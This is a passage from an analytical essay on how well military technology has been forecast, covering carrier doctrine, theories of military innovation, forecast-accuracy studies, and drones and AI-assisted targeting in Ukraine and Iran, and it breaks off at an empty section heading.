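Britain also led with the aircraft carrier. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Post-War* describes HMS *Argus*, introduced in September 1918, as the first ship with a full-length flat deck. In March 1922 the US Navy finished converting a coal ship, the *Langley*, into its first carrier. Yet by 1939, according to NIDS, Japan's defence research institute, Britain had only obsolete carriers and aircraft and had fallen far behind the United States and Japan.

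Benbow (2017), in *British naval aviation in World War II*, blames Britain's neglect of naval aviation on small budgets, an unclear national strategy and the creation of the RAF in 1918. The RAF took over the navy's aircraft and experienced airmen, and gave air power at sea a very low priority. British officers who wanted to fly now joined a service that promoted people who believed in bombing cities. The Admiralty also made mistakes and was slow to see what aircraft could do to warships.

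The RAF had a large say in how British carriers worked, which even affected how many aircraft they held. Naval Gazing (2024) explains that American crews kept most of their planes parked on deck. After each landing they moved the plane forward, behind a barrier that would stop the next plane if it missed the arresting wires. The British kept their planes in the hangar below. This was safer but left room for fewer planes, and what was good for pilots in peacetime wasn't always best in war.

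Hush-Kit's *Fleet Air Arm Myths No 4* (2020) defends the Admiralty, which spent two decades trying to get its air arm back and built more carriers than the rules really allowed. This defence is fair, and it strengthens the organisational explanation, because the navy fell behind while another service controlled its aircraft, even though it wanted carriers and built them.

The United States and Japan had to plan for the Pacific. The Association for Asian Studies' *Passing the Baton* explains that Japan had to defend a long chain of islands, and carriers offered mobile airfields it could afford. A 1922 treaty limited battlecruisers, so the United States turned two unfinished ones into the large carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which it then used in yearly exercises. In 1929 aircraft from the *Saratoga* surprised the defenders of the Panama Canal, and in 1932 aircraft from the *Lexington*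 made a mock attack on Pearl Harbor.

Even so, the American navy entered the war without knowing how to fight with several carriers at once. *Strategic Adaptation Under Fire* (Jones, 2026) describes the battles around Guadalcanal in late 1942, where carriers sailed alone or in loose pairs, radio links were makeshift and shipboard controllers could not reliably direct the fighters. The *Wasp* and the *Hornet* sank, and the *Enterprise* was badly damaged. The *Enterprise*'s captain wrote that "what is urgently needed is a sound doctrine".

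Over the next eighteen months the navy developed a way to operate many carriers together. Rear Admiral Frederick Sherman proposed keeping carriers in tight groups that launched and landed their planes on a common schedule. New radios, better radar displays and equipment that identified friendly aircraft let a control room on each ship follow the whole air battle. From mid-1943 the entire Pacific Fleet used the same instructions, so carriers could move between groups without retraining. By early 1944 a force of many carriers could keep a steady stream of aircraft over a target.

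Japan started the war with better carrier planes and more experienced pilots, but it trained new pilots slowly and in small numbers, so it could not replace the men it lost at Midway and afterwards. Carriers had existed for more than twenty years, and the main change between 1942 and 1944 was in how the Americans organised and trained their forces to use them.

### Horowitz on money and organisation

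The political scientist Michael Horowitz developed his *adoption-capacity theory* from cases like these. According to a review of his 2010 book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, *The Diffusion of Military Power*, the theory holds that whether a country adopts an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much the armed forces must change their recruiting, training and operations. Horowitz argues that expensive innovations favour rich and powerful states. Innovations that need great organisational change can shift power away from those states, because old, successful organisations find such change hardest.

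Carriers require a great deal of money and reorganisation, so most navies never tried to copy the American system. They either relied on the United States or bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten its carriers. Nuclear weapons are also very expensive, but they require less reorganisation, and a country can build up a programme over many years. Suicide bombing is cheap, but a group must recruit and train people in a completely different way. Al-Qaeda adopted it, but the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, which were older and had succeeded with other methods, never did.

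The theory helps explain why forecasters get the timing wrong. They can look up the price of a ship, but it is much harder to measure how willing a navy is to promote pilots over gunnery officers. It is also easy to decide afterwards that the winner must have been more adaptable. Horowitz partly avoids this problem by using signs visible beforehand, such as an organisation's age.

Missing complements don't explain why the submarine campaign of 1917 failed, since the U-boats had nearly everything they needed.

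### Do civilians or officers make armed forces change?

Two American political scientists disagree about who makes armed forces change. Barry Posen argued in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) that armed forces rarely innovate on their own, because new methods upset routines and careers. In his view, they change when civilian leaders become frightened of an enemy and intervene, often with help from an officer who disagrees with his own service. In his clearest example, British air defence, Chamberlain's government paid for fighters and backed Dowding while the Air Staff wanted bombers.

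Stephen Rosen replied in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that civilians seldom know enough to redesign a military service and that rebel officers seldom have the standing. In his account, peacetime innovation succeeds when respected senior officers form a new idea of how to win and create a path to promotion for younger officers who practise it. The process can take a generation. He pointed out that RAF officers had been working out how to direct fighters from the ground since the First World War, so the government sped up work on British air defence that was already under way.

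American carriers fit Rosen's account better than Posen's. The US Navy set up a Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921, and from the mid-1920s only aviators could command carriers, so a pilot could hope to become an admiral. In the Royal Navy, flying was a poor way to reach the top. Civilians also played a part, because Congress passed the law on who could command. Jones also finds that the wartime reforms began with memos and proposals from individual admirals, and that the navy as a whole adopted them only later.

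Germany's storm battalions don't fit either account well. They began with Captain Willy Rohr and Bernhard Reddemann, an army reservist who worked for the fire service. Harvey describes how the high command ordered training in Rohr's methods across the army in October 1916, and Germany had sixteen storm battalions by early 1917. German units also passed lessons to one another without waiting for headquarters. An army in daily combat can see within weeks whether a new method works. In peacetime nobody has such evidence, so a minister's support or an officer's chance of promotion matters more.

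### Assuming what the enemy will not do

Churchill's belief that no civilised power would sink merchant ships without warning is the best-known assumption of this type, but Germany's leaders made several in 1914. Van Evera reports that many Germans expected weaker states to give in to a rising power or join it. In February 1914 Gottlieb von Jagow, who ran the German foreign ministry, predicted that Britain would stay neutral because it feared the German fleet. On 3 August, the day before German troops invaded Belgium, the chief of the general staff still hoped that the Belgians would come to terms, but Belgium fought and Britain declared war.

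Officers may come to believe such things because their plans depend on them. The notes in Knowledge Should Be Free describe how early versions of Germany's plan to attack France discussed its dangers, including new enemies if Germany invaded Belgium, a quick Russian attack and a shortage of troops. Later versions omitted these worries, though nobody had resolved them. The staff was convinced that Germany had to win quickly and that every other plan was worse. Holtzendorff was in a similar position in 1916, when he assumed that the British would not accept rationing.

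This explanation does not apply to the machine gun, because every army in 1914 expected its enemies to use it as much as they could.

### Uncertainty that nobody could remove

Some errors were nobody's fault. When Baldwin said in 1932 that the bomber would always get through, radar was still three years away, and thinking carefully about bombers would not have revealed it. Accurate predictions can also be very hard to tell from fanciful ones when they are made. Echevarria (1998), in *Tomorrow's Army*, compares military planners of the 1990s with those of a century earlier, since both had to sort through predictions, "some fantastic, some prescient".

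Between the wars, American admirals underestimated the aircraft carrier. Their exercises suggested that carriers could strike alone, but the official reports focused on what had gone wrong. In 1939 Admiral Ernest King, a strong supporter of naval aviation, still advised against using carriers for sustained attacks because they were vulnerable while launching and landing planes. Jones considers this caution a reasonable response to small budgets and incomplete evidence. The aircraft of 1929 were slow biplanes with light bombs, so a navy that scrapped its battleships that year would have depended on engines that nobody had built yet.

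Officials also have a motive to claim that nobody could have known, as Hurd did about submarines in Britain's official history. One way to check such a claim is to ask whether a test available at the time would have answered the question. The RAF could have learned in the 1920s how often its crews missed, and its own trial in 1937 gave a strong hint, but it had no way to test whether a bombed country would surrender.

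A correct forecast is stronger evidence that a weapon's consequences were foreseeable when the forecaster gave reasons that others could examine, as Fisher did, because it is less likely to have been a lucky guess. Uncertainty is a particularly poor excuse for misjudging MIRVs, since American officials had correctly estimated the number of Soviet warheads several years in advance.

### The cases compared

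No single explanation covers all seven weapons. The table gives a rough judgement of how much each one contributed to the errors.

| Weapon | Institutional interest | Neglect of adaptation | Missing complements | Assumed restraint or weakness | Real uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine gun | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Submarine | Little | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Bomber | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
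| Atomic bomb | Partly | No | Little | Partly | Yes |
| MIRV | Yes | No | No | No | Little |
| Tank | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Aircraft carrier | Yes | Little | Yes | No | Yes |

Interest explains why the American government went ahead with MIRVs despite an accurate forecast. Several causes reinforced one another in the RAF's misjudgment of the bomber. The RAF needed to believe in bombing, lacked the navigation equipment to do it well, and expected little from enemy defences, so an officer who corrected for only one of these would still have made a poor forecast.

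## How accurate have forecasts about military technology been?

To measure how often forecasts go wrong, researchers have to collect forecasts without regard to how they turned out and score them all, rather than rely on famous misjudgements. Few have done this for military technology, and the results depend heavily on the scoring method.

### Predictions from the 1990s about 2020

*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory, is one of the few attempts to assess the accuracy of such forecasts. Kott and Perconti searched for works published between 1990 and 2000 that described the military technology of 2020, and chose five: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of an army study group and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer.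 They took 81 specific statements from these works, for example that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout, or that swarms of armed drones could destroy many ground targets. They left out vague statements, purely naval or air technology, nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and anything about strategy.

Ten senior Army scientists then independently scored the statements in the fields they knew, from 0 ("not true at all") to 1 ("entirely true"). A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, any country had a finished system that had passed its tests, a company was selling one, or an armed force was using one, even as an experiment. When the scorers disagreed, Kott and Perconti went with the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the subject best.

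The average score was 0.76. The 38 statements about sensors, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. In two tests by Kott and Perconti, the probability of getting a gap this large by chance was below 4 per cent.

The same gap appears in older forecasts about civilian life. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002) judged that about 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, but fewer than about half in every other field. A writer at Open Philanthropy found the scoring method reasonable enough not to repeat the exercise. Albright's explanation is that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters only had to assume this would continue. Most weapons had no similar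 trend for forecasters to extend.

### What a score of 0.76 can show

A forecast received full marks if even one working prototype existed anywhere in the world. The score shows that forecasters were good at naming machines that someone would build, but it doesn't measure whether armies bought them in large numbers or whether they worked well against an enemy.

The 0.76 figure also doesn't measure how hard the predictions were. Major weapons take decades to develop, and O'Hanlon points out that many of those in service around 2020, such as the F-35 fighter, were already in research or testing in 2000. We can't tell how much skill 0.76 represents without knowing how a simple guess would have scored.

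The scores for particular groups of weapons are even less reliable. Forecasts about weapons that fire at targets in plain view scored lowest, at 0.50, but this group had only nine statements, and four of them formed two contradictory pairs. In one pair, O'Hanlon wrote that neither aircraft nor ground vehicles would have laser weapons, while the novel and the magazine article described aircraft shooting each other down with lasers. The other pair concerned electromagnetic guns. At most one statement in each pair could be entirely true, so the group could hardly have scored above 0.78.

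Stricter scoring gives much worse results. Kott and Perconti cite a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues in which only 14 per cent of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead succeeded. To succeed, a forecast had to get the date right to within 30 per cent, so a device predicted for twenty years' time had to appear between 14 and 26 years after the forecast. Kott and Perconti accepted any predicted technology that existed by 2020, even if it had arrived decades early.

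They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so a statement that something was possible if research went well became a statement that it would happen. This makes the forecasts easier to score, but it prevents anyone from checking whether the forecasters were more confident when they were right.

Kott and Perconti scored only the technologies that somebody had predicted, which they acknowledge and which is the most serious gap in their study. If all five sources had missed the most important weapon of 2020, the average score would not have changed. This matters because an army may suffer much more from failing to foresee a weapon than from expecting one that never comes.

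### The "revolution in military affairs"

According to *The Unfinished Revolution in Military Affairs*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment concluded in the early 1990s that the world was probably entering a "revolution in military affairs". Believers often cited Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles about every two years, and argued that other military technology was starting to improve as fast. Some expected tanks to be replaced by light vehicles that could travel at up to 200 kilometres an hour and relied on sensors instead of heavy armour for protection. Others said new sensors would make the oceans transparent, which would have made submarines useless. Many wanted the United States to cut its forces and its commitments abroad to pay for the change.

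In his 2000 book, O'Hanlon, a sceptic of the supposed revolution in military affairs, rated 29 technologies by how fast he expected them to advance by 2020. "Moderate" meant improving by a couple of tens of per cent at most, "high" meant perhaps 50 to 100 per cent, and "revolutionary" meant doing important things on the battlefield that had been impossible before. He graded these forecasts in *A Retrospective on the So-Called Revolution in Military Affairs, 2000-2020* (O'Hanlon 2018).

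| Rating in 2000 | Moderate in 2018 | High in 2018 | Revolutionary in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate (19 technologies) | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| High (8) | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Revolutionary (2) | 0 | 0 | 2 |

He kept 19 of his 29 ratings, fewer than the 24 that someone would have got right by writing "moderate" every time. All eight of his "high" ratings turned out wrong, seven because he had expected too much and one, robotics, because he had expected too little. In his favour, he picked out computer hardware and software as revolutionary, and those two mattered far more than most of the list. The count doesn't reflect this because it gives fuels the same weight as computers.

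O'Hanlon may also have graded leniently. He left infrared and other optical sensors at "moderate", although he reports that infrared detectors had up to 100 times as many pixels as twenty years earlier. He admits that this rating is debatable.

His explanation of his two big misses is more useful than the grades. First, he underrated robotics because he looked at technologies one at a time, while drones came from combining small computers with many other devices. The wars after the attacks of September 2001 also gave the American military an urgent reason to develop drones. Second, although he correctly predicted enormous progress in computing, he did not foresee that armed forces would build computers into nearly everything and so expose nearly everything to cyberattack. He thinks this may be the most consequential development of the period.

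O'Hanlon concluded in 2018 that change had been mostly gradual rather than revolutionary. Tanks and large warships were still in service, and drones had taken over some jobs without replacing older weapons. The oceans were still opaque, because light and radio waves could not pass through more than one or two hundred metres of water. The American Conservative's *Grading the Pentagon's Joint Vision 2020* is much harsher about the military's own plan from 2000, calling it naive and shortsighted. Both assessments predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, so some people who predicted a revolution in the 1990s may have been early rather than wrong.

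In a companion paper, O'Hanlon (2018) applied his method to the years from 2020 to 2040. He thought these decades might bring faster change than the previous two, partly because progress in computers could extend to AI and because China and Russia could now afford to compete. O'Hanlon (2022) repeated this view, but it is too early to judge its accuracy.

### Machines and their effects

Two cases suggest that it is easier to predict what a military technology will do than what effects it will have. O'Hanlon predicted advances in computing but missed the vulnerability they created. Admiral Holtzendorff foresaw how much shipping German submarines would sink in 1917 but not how Britain would respond.

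The most direct test of forecasting accuracy is fifty years old and covers technology in general. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were in the process of coming true. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

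The longest record of forecasts about war is *The Future of War* (2017), a history by the British strategist Lawrence Freedman that covers novelists as well as officials. Military History and Heritage Victoria's review of the book summarises his finding that predictions about war have almost always been wrong. They failed less often because of mistakes about engineering than because someone crossed a human, political or moral line that nobody had expected them to cross. In 1912, for example, Arthur Conan Doyle wrote a story in which submarines sank passenger ships. British admirals accepted that submarines could do this but dismissed the idea that anyone would use them to attack civilians, as Churchill did when he answered Fisher.

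According to Lawfare's review, Freedman argues that war is hard to predict mainly because its future depends on choices that people have not yet made. Better data may therefore not help much. E-International Relations' *Review* describes one of his examples, a statistical model of civil wars up to 2050. Its makers published their first results in 2009 and had to revise the model substantially because it had not predicted the war in Syria, which began in 2011. Freedman also finds that new technology has often encouraged hopes of a quick and easy victory, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Future of War*. He criticises those who put their faith in precise weapons in the 1990s for overlooking how clever enemies would counter them.

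Freedman's book can't show how often forecasts were wrong, because he chose his examples for what they reveal about their time. Modern War Institute's *Lawrence Freedman, The Future of War* notes that he includes writers who got it right. Historians also change their minds about what people expected. *Imagined War* (Morgan-Owen, 2025) reports that recent research has overturned the idea that a "short war illusion", the best-known failed forecast, led Europe's leaders to risk fighting in 1914. The war plans of 1914 did aim at a quick victory, but a general may plan for a short war because he thinks it is the only kind he can win, even if he isn't confident that he will get one.

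A little evidence also points the other way. Kott and Perconti remarked that many of their five sources' predictions about how armies would fight in 2020 seemed exceptionally accurate. But they left these predictions out of their scoring, and a loosely worded prediction can easily seem accurate in hindsight.

The evidence suggests that forecasts of a technology's effects are worse than forecasts of the technology itself, though only Wise measured the difference, and his sample was not about weapons. Forecasts of effects can also be expected to fail more often because they require more things to go as predicted. Suppose a new machine has a 76 per cent chance of working as predicted. For the predicted effect to follow, the enemy must also fail to counter it, and a government must respond as the forecaster expects. If each of those is also 76 per cent likely, and the three are independent, the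 whole forecast has only a 44 per cent chance of coming true.

### Rehearsing the war with Japan

Wargames can help with this problem because they put someone in charge of the enemy's choices. Between the world wars, students at the US Naval War College repeatedly simulated war with Japan on charts. One team commanded the American fleet and another the Japanese, and each tried to thwart the other's plans. The 1923 rules ran to 110 pages and covered gunfire, torpedoes, mines, submarines and aircraft.

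Much of the games' fame comes from Admiral Chester Nimitz, a former student who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the Second World War. A Hoover Institution essay quotes a 1960 lecture in which he told the college that students had played the war in so many ways that "nothing that happened during the War was a surprise". Another version of the remark makes an exception for the kamikaze, the Japanese pilots who deliberately crashed into ships. The historian Craig Symonds repeats that version in Naval History and Heritage Command's *Nimitz Diary Unveils Naval War College Legacy of Learning*.

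Nimitz's remark is weak evidence that the games predicted the war. He made it fifteen years after the war ended, to the college that had trained him, so hindsight bias may have shaped his memory. In the Hoover Institution's recorded discussion *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), a professor at the college says that the college and Nimitz, by then retired, worked out the familiar wording by letter around 1962.

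The games missed other things besides the kamikaze. The college did not know how good Japanese torpedoes were, and it could only guess at the armour on Japanese decks. Its rules left out lucky hits, so a ship like the British battlecruiser *Hood*, which blew up in 1941, would have stayed afloat in a game. The navy still had to learn in combat how to operate several carriers together.

A deeper problem with the claim is that if students play a war in enough different ways, one of the games is bound to resemble whatever happens. Playing many versions may prepare officers well, but they still won't know which one to expect.

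A war game in 1933 is much better evidence of what the method could do. The US Navy then planned to sail straight across the Pacific and relieve the Philippines. In the game, the Americans won the battle as usual, but Manila fell before they could reach it. The captain who evaluated the games also noticed that most of the American battleships were damaged below the waterline. They would have to keep pumping out water, and the southern Philippines had no dry dock where they could be repaired. The Japanese would go home, repair their ships and win the next battle. The head of the navy read the captain's report and changed the plan to a step-by-step advance, which is how the United States later fought the war in the Pacific.

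This game worked because it tested a plan against facts about docks and distances, which didn't require a correct guess about what Japan would do. The naval historian Norman Friedman believes such games made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to the navy's transformation (*Winning a Future War*, 2018). StrategyPage's review of his book points out that the navy could also use games to try things that were too dangerous for real exercises, such as fighting at night.

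A wargame can also produce the result its organiser wants. Admiral William Sims, who ran the college after the First World War, used its games to argue that the naval treaty of 1922 was a bad deal for the United States. His games overstated the power of British guns, and the American fleet did better with the correct figures.

### How well do experts judge the odds?

Wise found that technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and that specialists did no better in their own subject. Panels of experts may do better than individuals. In the *Delphi method*, panel members give their estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. Kott and Perconti describe a test of this method in which forecasters judged in 1981 whether each of 18 developments in mental health care would occur. By 2011 they had been right about 13. Tossing a coin would get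 at least 13 right about one time in twenty, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

Much better data exist on the people who use forecasts in defence ministries. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman surveyed 1,894 officers and civilian officials at four military colleges in North America and Europe between 2015 and 2023. They made 63,130 judgements of how likely statements were to be true. Most were about the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some were about the future.

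The officials were far too confident. Statements they called 90 per cent likely were true only 57 per cent of the time, and statements they called 10 per cent likely were true 32 per cent of the time. Jeffrey Friedman also calculated each person's *Brier score*, which is the average squared gap between the probability given and the outcome, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25. The officials averaged 0.28, and 68 per cent of them scored worse than 0.25. They could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit.

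Two minutes of reading about this bias improved the average from 0.291 to 0.274, which was still worse than admitting ignorance. These were quick answers to a survey, and professional analysts who take their time may do better. Jeffrey Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts that found the analysts too cautious. Another study, of 199 American intelligence judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons, found that analysts were overconfident at first but improved over time.

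### Forecasting tournaments

In a forecasting tournament, many people give probabilities for the same clearly worded questions, and the organisers score them when the answers are known. The best-known example, the Good Judgment Project, collected nearly a million forecasts about world politics from thousands of volunteers. Events that the volunteers called 95 per cent likely happened about 85 per cent of the time, so the volunteers were overconfident too, but much less so than the officials. The project identified a small group of unusually accurate people, whom it called *superforecasters*.

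For a later tournament, held from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages, in which participants had incentives to forecast accurately and to give reasons that improved other people's forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, including questions on nuclear weapons, bioweapons, energy and AI.

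The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters badly underestimated progress in AI. For the results that occurred on three tests of AI models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought only 2.3 per cent likely. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, expecting hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

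The result for AI complicates the finding that information technology is easier to forecast. Kott and Perconti asked whether a device would exist by a certain year, while forecasters in the tournament had to predict how good AI would be by a certain date. It was much easier to predict that computers would keep improving than to predict by how much.

Across all 38 questions, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. O'Hanlon's ratings would also have been more accurate if he had rated everything "moderate". Simple rules do well when most things change slowly, but a rule that assumes no change will miss every surprise.

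Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than choosing the right kind of forecaster. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it was more accurate than assuming no change, but it was not clearly more accurate than extending the existing trend.

The institute also found no link between how well people did on these questions and their views about dangers later this century, such as nuclear war or an AI catastrophe. A good score over three years is therefore little help in deciding whose long-term warnings to believe. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030.

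## What have drones and AI done in recent wars, compared with what was expected?

In the autumn of 2020, Azerbaijan defeated Armenian forces in a six-week war over Nagorno-Karabakh. Videos of its drones destroying tanks and guns persuaded many commentators that war had changed permanently. AI raised similar expectations in February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran using software that proposes targets. The war in Ukraine and the conflict with Iran are not over, so any conclusions are provisional, but both have lasted long enough to test some of the claims.

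### Large drones after 2020

The best-known drone of 2020 was the Turkish TB2, a propeller aircraft flown from the ground that can circle for about a day and drop small guided bombs. In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) collected opinions of such drones. Some people called them a "magic bullet". A German military institute thought Germany's army would hardly have stood a chance against an enemy equipped like Azerbaijan. Believers in a drone revolution mainly claimed that drones could slip past air defences and so favour the attacker, that they were cheap enough for weak states to catch up with strong ones, and that they would make close combat unnecessary.

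Calcara and colleagues rejected all three, arguing that air warfare has been a *hider-finder competition* since the 1960s. Modern air defences can destroy almost any aircraft they can find and track, so pilots have to stay hidden, for example by flying low or jamming the radars. The defenders have to hide too, because an active radar reveals its position. A large drone is slow and depends on a radio link, so it does badly in this competition without expensive support from other aircraft, jammers and skilled crews. Ground troops can also hide, so somebody still has to go in and fight them.

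They tested this on the wars in western Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, which believers in the revolution had cited as proof. The outcomes depended heavily on whether each side had air defences, jamming equipment and trained people. The believers had based their view on how drones performed against poorly defended armies.

The war in Ukraine was a harder test, and it showed that Calcara and colleagues were right about large drones. Ukraine's TB2s destroyed Russian vehicles in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion, but they became rare over the front once Russia had organised its air defences. When Ukraine asked for the Gray Eagle, a larger American drone, one of its air force pilots gave it "a 90% chance that it will be shot down", according to Lawfare.

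However, the paper's title is broader than its evidence. A footnote limits the study to drones weighing more than 600 kilograms at take-off, but the drones that came to dominate the fighting in Ukraine weigh only a few kilograms.

### Small drones, jamming and fibre-optic cable

A *first-person-view* (FPV) drone is a small quadcopter with a camera and an explosive charge. The pilot wears goggles that show the camera's video and flies the drone into a vehicle, a trench or a single soldier. Each drone costs a few hundred dollars, so an army can afford to lose several for every hit.

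CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, found that drones had not given either side in Ukraine a decisive edge. Their effects were mostly local, and each side quickly copied the other's inventions because many of the parts were ordinary commercial products. The finding about copying has held up better than the one about limited effects. A year later, in February 2025, researchers at RUSI, a London defence institute, estimated that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 per cent of the Russian equipment damaged or destroyed, and Ukrainian officials have given similar shares for soldiers killed and wounded.

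Those shares are uncertain. Drones film their own strikes and shells usually leave no record of whom they hit, so counts based on video will favour drones. A drone may also finish off a tank that a mine has already stopped, and Ukrainian officials have a reason to praise a weapon their country makes. But the change is too large for these problems to explain fully. If artillery caused about 85 per cent of Russian casualties up to the summer of 2023, as Stephen Biddle assumed, drones overtook it within about two years.

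Jamming is the main defence against FPV drones. A jammer fills the drone's frequencies with noise, and the pilot loses the picture, often in the last few hundred metres. Changing frequencies helps only until the enemy finds the new ones. Both armies therefore also fly drones that unreel a hair-thin glass fibre behind them. The fibre carries the picture and the pilot's commands, so the enemy has no radio signal to jam or to trace back to the pilot. But the spool adds weight, the fibre can snag or break, and the fibre's length limits the drone's range.

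The other answer to jamming is AI. The pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. A program on the drone then follows that shape in the camera image and steers towards it, even if the link fails. The American defence analyst John Arquilla reports in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* (2026) that the Ukrainians have thousands more drones than trained operators, so one person often guides several into the area and identifies the targets before AI takes over for the strike.

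People still make most of the decisions. Every Ukrainian drone company interviewed for an Air Force Times article insisted that a human operator always decides on the final strike. A Hoover Institution essay explains that armies have not automated more because image-recognition models become less reliable the more a scene differs from their training images, and battlefields are full of scenes that no one had photographed in advance.

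A Russian attack in the summer of 2026 came closer to full autonomy. According to The New York Times, an AI-guided drone killed three Ukrainian civilians. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who wants a ban on autonomous weapons, writes that the Russians launched the drone towards a petrol station, where it recognised the propane tanks and crashed into them. Sparrow doubts that it was fully autonomous, because people had chosen both the station and the kind of object to hit. It might still count under the United Nations chair's reading, if it chose which tank to hit. Sparrow adds that Israel's Harpy, which circles until an enemy radar comes on and then dives into it, has worked similarly for decades. The Russians' use of a widely available Nvidia chip and the civilian deaths seemed new to him.

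This table compares the three claims of 2020 with the record up to late 2026.

| Claim about drones | Large drones | Small drones in Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| They get past air defences and favour the attacker. | Wrong against a well-organised defence | Many get through, but they have mostly helped the defender |
| They let weaker armies catch up. | Mostly wrong, because they need costly support | Partly right, though the stronger army copies them |
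| They make close combat unnecessary. | Wrong | Wrong so far, though they make it very dangerous to move near the front |

Few people on either side of the argument foresaw that drones themselves would strengthen the defence. Arquilla writes that AI-equipped drones have helped Ukraine slow a much larger Russian army to a daily advance slower than the British advance on the Somme. Calcara and colleagues were right that drones would not favour the attacker, but they expected air defences and jamming to be the reason. Instead, small drones help the defender because they can watch the ground in front of a defended line and strike whatever crosses it.

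T. X. Hammes, a retired American Marine officer whom Calcara and colleagues counted among the enthusiasts, also deserves some credit. In 2016 he was writing about "small, smart, and cheap weapons" and wanted the United States to buy fewer expensive ones. In 2022 Calcara and colleagues advised governments to be cautious about rebuilding their forces around drones. That was good advice about the TB2, but an army that applied it to small drones would have been badly unprepared two years later.

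### How software turns data into a target

In Ukraine, AI mostly helps a drone reach a target that a person has already found. In the Iran war, it also helped find targets and decide how to attack them. The American program for this is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It began in 2017 as Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to sort through more drone video than analysts could watch.

Maven combines satellite and drone pictures, radar signals and intercepted communications on one map. Image-recognition software marks objects that look like targets, such as missile launchers. An officer can ask for a list of all launchers or all radar stations, ranked by importance. For each target, the system suggests which unit is best placed to strike, which weapon to use, how much fuel the aircraft will need and what route to take. After the attack, it reads the damage reports and produces a new list,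 which takes minutes according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). A language model, at first Anthropic's Claude, scans and summarises documents. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to let its models be used for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and has recruited OpenAI and other companies instead.

A person approves each target after Maven suggests it and before the strike, so Maven is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a Palantir conference in March 2026 that commanders could do all this by clicking on a screen in one system instead of using eight or nine. But the officer who approves a target usually sees only what the software has put together. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London institute, warns that *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's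 answer without checking it, could turn approval into a formality.

Targeting buildings and bases is usually slower. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes how the American military lists these *deliberate targets* years before a war. Analysts study satellite photographs, military lawyers check the lists, and reviewers look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something looks odd, the reviewers can ask for software to compare old and new pictures in detail. The military mostly uses AI for targets that are unknown or moving.

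Israel's Habsora ("the Gospel") similarly searches intelligence data for sites that may belong to an enemy such as Hamas and recommends them as targets. The Israeli military says that an analyst must confirm each one, but outsiders can't check how carefully analysts do this. Arquilla believes that they tend to defer to the software and that this is one reason the bombing of Gaza killed so many civilians. The death toll alone can't show whether he is right, because it also depends on how many civilian deaths commanders were willing to accept for each target.

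### Three minutes for each target

The campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. According to the White House, American forces alone had hit more than 13,000 targets by the end of the 38th day.

Arquilla puts the rate in the opening weeks at about 500 targets a day, or just under three minutes per target. The White House total averages about 340 a day over the whole 38 days, or just over four minutes per target. Arquilla blames the US Air Force's obsession with speed. Under an initiative called Dragon, the Air Force hopes eventually to hit 1,000 targets an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds.

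Arquilla's three-minute figure is the length of a day divided by the number of targets, so it shows how fast the whole organisation had to work. One person checking every target in turn would have three minutes for each, but fifty teams working in parallel around the clock could each spend almost two and a half hours on a target. Reviewers had also examined many of the fixed targets before the war. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) calls it a misunderstanding to think that software had removed people from the decisions. We would need the military's own records to know how long anyone looked at a particular target.

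### The school at Minab

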